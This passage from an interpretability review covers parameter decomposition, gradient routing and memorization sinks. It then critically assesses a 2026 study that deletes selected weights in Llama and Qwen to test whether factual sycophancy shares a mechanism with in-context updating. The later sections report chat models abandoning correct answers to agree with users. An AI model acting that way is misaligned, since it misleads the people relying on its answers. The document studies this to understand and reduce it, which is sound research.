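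Deleting the top-left weight would damage both jobs. Wanda would score the weights identically on the two kinds of input, because the inputs have the same size. A set difference would then discard every selected weight as shared, even though the jobs separate perfectly.

Parameter decomposition searches for parts like A and B. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a complete small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. VPD learns the parts and a way to predict when each is needed.

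1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of *subcomponents*. Each one reads a single direction in the incoming activations and writes to a single direction in the output. A remainder term covers anything the sum leaves out.
2. Train a second network to assign each subcomponent a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that removing any fraction of it should leave the output unchanged.
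3. Replace each subcomponent with a partly removed version, run the model, and compare its output with the original.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and their importances to keep the outputs close while marking as few subcomponents as possible important. Further penalties discourage subcomponents that are needed too often and keep the remainder small.

A causal importance applies to one token in one text, so it can reveal rare uses that get lost when SNIP or Wanda summarizes a whole calibration set.

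### Testing whether unused parts can be left out

In the third step, a subcomponent with importance *g* is multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays fully on. If g is 0, it can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.7.

Switching off all the low-importance subcomponents together would be a weaker test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could appear unused, although removing either one alone changes the score by 5.

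The weaker test could also accept a useless decomposition, such as one with a separate subcomponent for every training example, each of which produces the right output when all the others are off. This lookup table would not show how the model works. It would fail if the supposedly unused subcomponents were partly switched on, because their outputs would interfere.

VPD therefore draws r at random in some runs of the model during training. Random draws can miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage, so VPD also uses gradient ascent to search adversarially for values of r that change the output as much as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this adversarial step, a search could find combinations of supposedly unused parts that made the output worse than random.

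The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million weights. VPD found 9,972 active subcomponents in the model's 24 matrices. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, were needed at each token. With random masking, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training computation.

The decomposition was less reliable under stronger attacks. The KL divergence between the masked and original outputs (zero if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unused parts still change the model's behavior drastically.

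Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because many inactive mechanisms add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, and a search could remove only the noise of one sign, leaving the rest uncancelled. They reduce this problem in evaluation by requiring the same values of r across a batch of texts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

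VPD also takes a lot of computation. The decomposition ran for 400,000 training steps. Based on its listed dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. But the decomposition covers the whole model, so researchers can reuse it to study different behaviors.

### Two explanations of one prediction

Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponents to study how the model continues "The princess lost", after which it gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched twice for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, once with random and adversarial masking and once by removing everything the search marked unimportant. They drew each result as a graph of how the selected subcomponents influence one another.

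| Search | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability under adversarial masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| With random and adversarial masking | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| With simple removal | 6 | 0.895 | less than 0.0005 |

The small graph is easy to understand. One path carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. With everything else off, these six subcomponents are sufficient to predict "her", even after "The lady lost".

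The two graphs do not fully explain how the model predicts "her". They raise the probability of "her" but do not suppress other paths that would lead to different words. Both give "her" a higher probability than the intact model does, which is possible because the searches rewarded a high probability and did not require it to match the intact model's 0.586. The large graph is also incomplete because adversarial masking lowers its probability for "her" below the intact model's.

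A second example compares the masks with a real deletion. The intact model gave the closing bracket in "< u , v >" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention-output subcomponents in layer 1 from the intact model lowered this to 0.015. Removing them from the graph lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masking, but left it at about 1.000 under simple masking, where everything outside the graph was turned off. Simple masking therefore failed to show that the intact model strongly depends on these subcomponents.

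Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that most learned masks in earlier work have the same weakness, because researchers trained them with all the discarded parts switched off. That seems plausible, but their evidence comes from masks over their own subcomponents in one small model. Researchers could check a mask over single weights directly by switching random fractions of the discarded weights back on and seeing whether the behavior remains.

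### What this means for single weights

The decomposition gives reason to doubt that a single weight is the natural unit of a mechanism. A subcomponent of one of the model's 768-by-768 matrices can involve all 589,824 entries of the matrix, although two lists of 768 numbers describe it completely. In one attention layer, every query and key subcomponent examined spanned more than one head. One of them had weights spread over several heads, and removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

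Deleting high-scoring individual weights can still disrupt such a mechanism, so a successful deletion does not show that the mechanism consists of those weights. Two selected sets with little overlap may also affect the same mechanism, because each could damage the same direction through different weights.

Evidence that subcomponents are useful places to edit is limited. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. They had also chosen the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it.

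We don't yet know whether the same approach would isolate refusal in a large chat model, because the decomposed model was trained only to predict text, not to refuse requests.

### Training a capability into chosen weights

Another approach is to choose which weights should hold a capability before the model learns it. Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. LACUNA used a similar restriction to plant personal details in known weights.

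*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested a version of gradient routing on text that models memorize because it appears repeatedly. In the feed-forward blocks, repeated texts could change only one group of units (the memorization units), and all other texts could change only another (the general units). The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, partly because the general units learned nothing from the repeated texts. Removing the memorization units also harmed general performance, and the harm grew as training continued.

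The general units had come to depend on the memorization units, even though repeated texts had never directly changed the general units. A researcher can therefore know exactly which weights certain examples changed and still be wrong about what the model will lose if those weights are removed.

Ghosal and colleagues designed memorization sinks to avoid this. Every text updates the shared units, and each repeated text also activates its own fixed set of extra units, the sinks. Training on other texts tends to overwrite what the shared units have memorized but does not change those sinks, so details of the repeated text build up there. Because the sinks are off for other texts, the shared units learn to work without them.

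The tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. After ordinary training, loss was far lower on repeated stories than on new ones. In models trained with sinks, removing the extra units closed more than half of this gap and left general performance about equal to an ordinary model's. The remaining gap suggests that some memorized information was still in the shared units, so its location is only partly known even here.

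These methods can make a capability easier to remove, but they do not show where an ordinary model would have stored it. Ghosal and colleagues' own tests suggest that an ordinary model may not keep it separate from its other capabilities. They trained small models on 100 stories repeated 128 times, either as natural text or with random strings of tokens attached. Removing the units identified by integrated gradients erased the random strings with little other damage, but was less effective at erasing the natural stories. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that training favors storing natural text in features the network already uses for general purposes.

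### Comparing the four approaches

The table compares the approaches on the six claims about dependence. "After deletion" means the method proposes a set of weights that researchers still have to remove.

| | Score-based selection | Activation patching | Learned masks | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers change | Nothing while scoring | Activations, usually of heads, blocks or layers | Many weights or components together | Directions within weight matrices |
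| Cost | One or a few passes through the data | One run per component, or two runs and a backward pass for estimates | Often thousands of training steps per behavior | A long training run for the whole model |
| Prediction for single weights | Yes, roughly, with SNIP; Wanda predicts only the change in a layer's output | No | No, the result describes a set | No, it predicts the effect of removing subcomponents |
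| Necessity | After deletion | Yes, for the difference between the prompts | After deletion, or if training included removal | Yes, for subcomponents on a given input, if the masking tests hold |
| Selectivity | After deletion and tests of other behaviors | After patching prompts for other behaviors | After deletion and tests of other behaviors | After removing subcomponents and testing other behaviors |
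| Stability | After repeating with new data | After repeating with new prompts | After repeating with new data and new random starts | After repeating the decomposition |
| Sufficiency | Only after deleting everything else | Yes, for restoring the difference between the prompts | Yes, but the mask may have created the behavior | Yes, for a given input, if the masking tests hold |
| Storage | Only after editing or retraining | Only after editing or retraining | Only after editing or retraining | Only after editing or retraining |

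## A worked assessment of a 2026 claim about sycophancy

When a user says the answer is B, a chat model will often abandon a correct answer and choose B. Researchers call this factual sycophancy and usually explain it as a side effect of training models to win people's approval. In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues proposed instead that it comes from in-context updating, their term for how models generally revise their answers when new information enters the prompt. On this account, models are sycophantic because they rely too much on a user's unsupported claim. If so, sycophancy and in-context updating should depend partly on the same weights, and the researchers tested this using importance scores and deletion.

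### The behavioral evidence

Shapira and colleagues first tested four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer far more often when the sentence cited an expert or a textbook than when it gave the user's own opinion. They also switched more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model is seeking the user's approval.

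Models that adopted fewer suggestions from users also adopted fewer from credible sources. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively.

Other studies partly support this. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that three open models deferred to wrong medical answers in proportion to the apparent authority of the person suggesting them. But *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agree with users regardless of the expertise they claim. Both findings could be true if models discount users' claims about themselves but not their claims about other sources.

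This evidence shows that deference and updating rise and fall together, but not that they depend on the same weights. Uncertainty could also explain the pattern, because a model that is unsure of its first answer would change it more easily no matter who challenged it.

### Selecting and deleting 1,000 weights

Shapira and colleagues ran the weight-level experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in the versions trained to follow instructions.

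1. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it gave in to the user, drawn equally from two sets of multiple-choice questions. In half, the user named a wrong answer. In the other half, the user only doubted the right one.
2. They scored every weight by −w·g, averaged over these responses with its sign. A high score predicts that deleting the weight will make giving in less likely.
3. They scored every weight again on 256 general instructions and 256 factual questions with no opinion attached, this time averaging absolute values.
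4. In each matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest scores from step 3. In Llama, this comes to about 350,000 weights.
5. They converted the step 2 scores of the remaining weights to percentile ranks within each matrix, pooled them, and set the top 1,000 to zero together, without recomputing any scores.

For comparison, they deleted one random set per model, matched for matrix and weight size. The paper does not report how they chose the 0.005% and the 1,000.

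The selection data contained no claims from credible sources. Any effect on how the model updates on such claims is therefore a real test of the hypothesis, because the procedure did not select for it.

| Measure | Llama, intact | After deletion | Qwen, intact | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user, new questions | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Gives in to the user, new dataset | 58.9% | 39.0% | 52.4% | 31.7% |
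| Gives in when the user adds an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 72.1% | 45.5% |
| Shift toward a wrong answer named by the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Shift toward a wrong answer named by a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Shift toward a correct answer named by a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The shifts are measured in log-odds, which can change even when the final answer stays the same. A shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 460, and a shift of 2.86 by about 17.

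### Prediction: partly supported

Deleting the selected weights changed the models' answers in the direction the scores predicted. Shapira and colleagues do not report whether the scores also predicted the size of the change, or whether they were accurate for any single weight. Their conclusions do not depend on either, because they rest on the measured effects. Comparing the sum of the 1,000 scores with the measured rise in loss would take only two passes through the 512 examples, one before the deletion and one after.

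### Necessity: partly supported

The researchers tested 12 combinations of dataset and user message. In all 12, deleting the weights made both models give in less often, by 29–43% in Llama and 32–62% in Qwen. Random deletion never changed the rate by more than half a percentage point. The models therefore need these weights to be as sycophantic as they were, but more than half of the behavior remained in 21 of the 24 cases (12 per model). These results support the paper's claim, which is only that deletion reduces sycophancy.

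The random control is easy to beat. Orgad and colleagues, who developed the method, added the harder test of deleting the next-ranked weights. The sycophancy paper does not report that test and gives no error bars for the effects.

The ranking rule may help explain why so much of the behavior survived. Percentile ranks spread the deletions over all the matrices, so about 800 of the 1,000 deletions in Llama fall in feed-forward blocks, regardless of which parts of the model produce the behavior.

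Yet attention heads seem to cause much of the sycophancy. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to the same Llama model in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. On questions where a user's opinion had changed the model's answer, they replaced the outputs of some early attention heads with those heads' outputs from a prompt without the opinion. Replacing the outputs of four heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

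That figure suggests that the quotas kept the deletion from concentrating where it would have had the most effect. It is not directly comparable with the effect of the deletion, because patching replaces a head's whole output at the last token and the test used only questions where the model had given in. Shapira and colleagues do not report how many of their selected weights belong to these heads, but anyone with the list of weights could count them.

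### Selectivity: supported for general abilities, not for updating

Across 12 tests of general ability, the largest drop was 3.2 percentage points in Llama and 3.7 in Qwen. A few of these tests could hardly have revealed any damage. On one two-choice task, for example, both intact models scored about 53%, barely better than guessing.

The same problem affects an important control. A model that had lost the ability to learn anything from its prompt would also stop updating. To rule this out, the researchers gave the models a few examples labeled with made-up words and asked them to label new ones. Llama's accuracy on movie reviews went from 90% to 88%, which is reassuring. But the intact Qwen model scored only 62% on one task, where guessing would score 50%, and 35% on another, where guessing would score 25%. Qwen had little of this ability to lose, so the control is much weaker for it.

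Deleting the weights reduced updating from reliable sources about as much as it reduced deference to users. The researchers compared the shift caused by a user with the shift caused by a reliable source for each of four kinds of claim. The percentage reductions in the two shifts never differed by more than about six points in either model. The largest reduction in Llama, 53%, was in the response to reliable sources that named the *correct* answer. These reductions are the paper's main result, and they are good evidence that the deleted weights are not specific to users or to false claims. The table of these results omits the random control, although that control had almost no effect in the other tests.

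The researchers claim only that the two behaviors depend on some of the same weights, and they describe separating them as an open goal. The experiment does not show that the behaviors are inseparable. The data used to choose which weights to protect included no examples of useful updating, so the method was not set up to preserve that behavior.

Two other papers suggest that some separation may be possible. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that yielding to pressure and yielding to evidence rely on overlapping units and attention heads. In some models, though, its method of steering activations reduced yielding to pressure with somewhat less harm to yielding to evidence. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement correspond to distinct sets of directions in a model's activations. The two could still share weights,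 since one weight can contribute to many directions.

Not every kind of sycophancy depends on the deleted weights. Llama's average rate of overly positive feedback on users' math, arguments and poems was 49.4% before the deletion and 49.9% after. Its excessive validation of users' personal judgments also hardly changed. Shapira and colleagues therefore limit their claim to factual sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) is consistent with this limit. It reports that this Llama model represents sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions more separately than a Gemma model does.

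Even factual sycophancy may combine two processes in Llama. After the deletion, claims that named an answer lost 35–53% of their effect, but claims that only cast doubt on one lost 11–17%. Chen, Ying and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the user named a wrong answer as when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Some of the heads specific to the second case appear to suppress the original answer instead of promoting a new one. Half of the data used to select the 1,000 weights expressed doubt, so selecting weights separately for each kind of pressure might produce rather different sets.

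### Stability: supported for similar data

Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection on three samples of examples. On average, two of the resulting sets shared 84.7% of their weights in Llama (IoU 0.735) and 69.9% in Qwen (IoU 0.538). By contrast, Li and colleagues found only low to moderate overlap between safety selections made with different datasets.

The two studies are hard to compare, however, because Li and colleagues used ten datasets, while the three sycophancy samples came from the same two question sets and used the same kinds of wording. The sycophancy paper does not report how many examples the samples shared, or test whether open-ended conversations would lead to the same weights.

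Qwen's figure may be lower because fewer answers determined its ranking. Its log-odds shifts are so large that it probably gave many of the answers used for scoring a probability near 1, and those answers would have had little effect on the ranking.

The researchers also followed the same procedure to select 1,000 weights using claims by reliable sources, with no user opinions in the data. This set shared 38.8% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen, while two random sets of this size would almost never share even one. The overlap between repeated sycophancy selections is a realistic ceiling, and the overlap between the two behaviors is a little under half of that in both models.

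A set selected for factual recall shared only about 1% of its weights with the sycophancy set, and the paper concludes that sycophancy and updating have a shared mechanism. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the recall questions were open-ended, while the other two datasets both asked for a letter after the prompt had mentioned one of the options. Protecting weights that matter for neutral multiple-choice questions should exclude many of the weights needed to answer with a letter, but not those that respond to an option mentioned in the prompt. The shared weights might respond to the mentioned option whether or not the prompt offers any evidence.

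Patching results give some reason to doubt this simpler explanation. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same when the questions were open-ended, and eight stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest element. These heads therefore do more than copy a letter, but nobody has shown that the shared weights have the same role.

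### Sufficiency and storage: not tested

The paper makes neither claim. A model reduced to the selected 1,000 weights would surely collapse, as Orgad and colleagues found with their own selections. Shapira and colleagues also did not edit the selected weights to control sycophancy, or retrain the models to see whether sycophancy came back.

The paper's weight-level evidence also cannot show where sycophancy comes from, because both models had already gone through chat training. Chen, Ying and colleagues compared Llama before and after that training. Seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same, but the chat model's ten strongest had, on average, more than twice the effect they had before. The tendency to take up a stated answer therefore existed before chat training and grew stronger with it, which leaves room for both explanations of sycophancy.

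### Three inexpensive checks

The first two checks below use scores that the researchers already have. The third requires one more selection, on about 512 new examples, and matters most for the paper's conclusion.

| Check | Possible results and what they would mean |
|---|---|
| Delete the next 1,000 weights in the ranking instead of the top 1,000 | A much smaller effect would show that the score distinguishes between weights even near the top. A similar effect would mean that the chosen 1,000 are an arbitrary part of a larger group. |
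| In Llama, delete the roughly 390 weights that the sycophancy and reliable-source sets share, then separately delete 390 of the others in the sycophancy set | If the unshared weights reduce only deference to users, the behaviors are partly separable. If they also reduce updating, the overlap figure understates how much the behaviors share. If they do little, the shared weights account for most of the effect. |
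| Select weights using prompts that name an option without endorsing it, such as "Reply with the letter of option B", and compare them with the shared weights | Almost no overlap would support the view that the shared weights respond to claims about the answer. A large overlap would suggest that they simply pick up named options, and would remove much of the support for a shared updating mechanism. |
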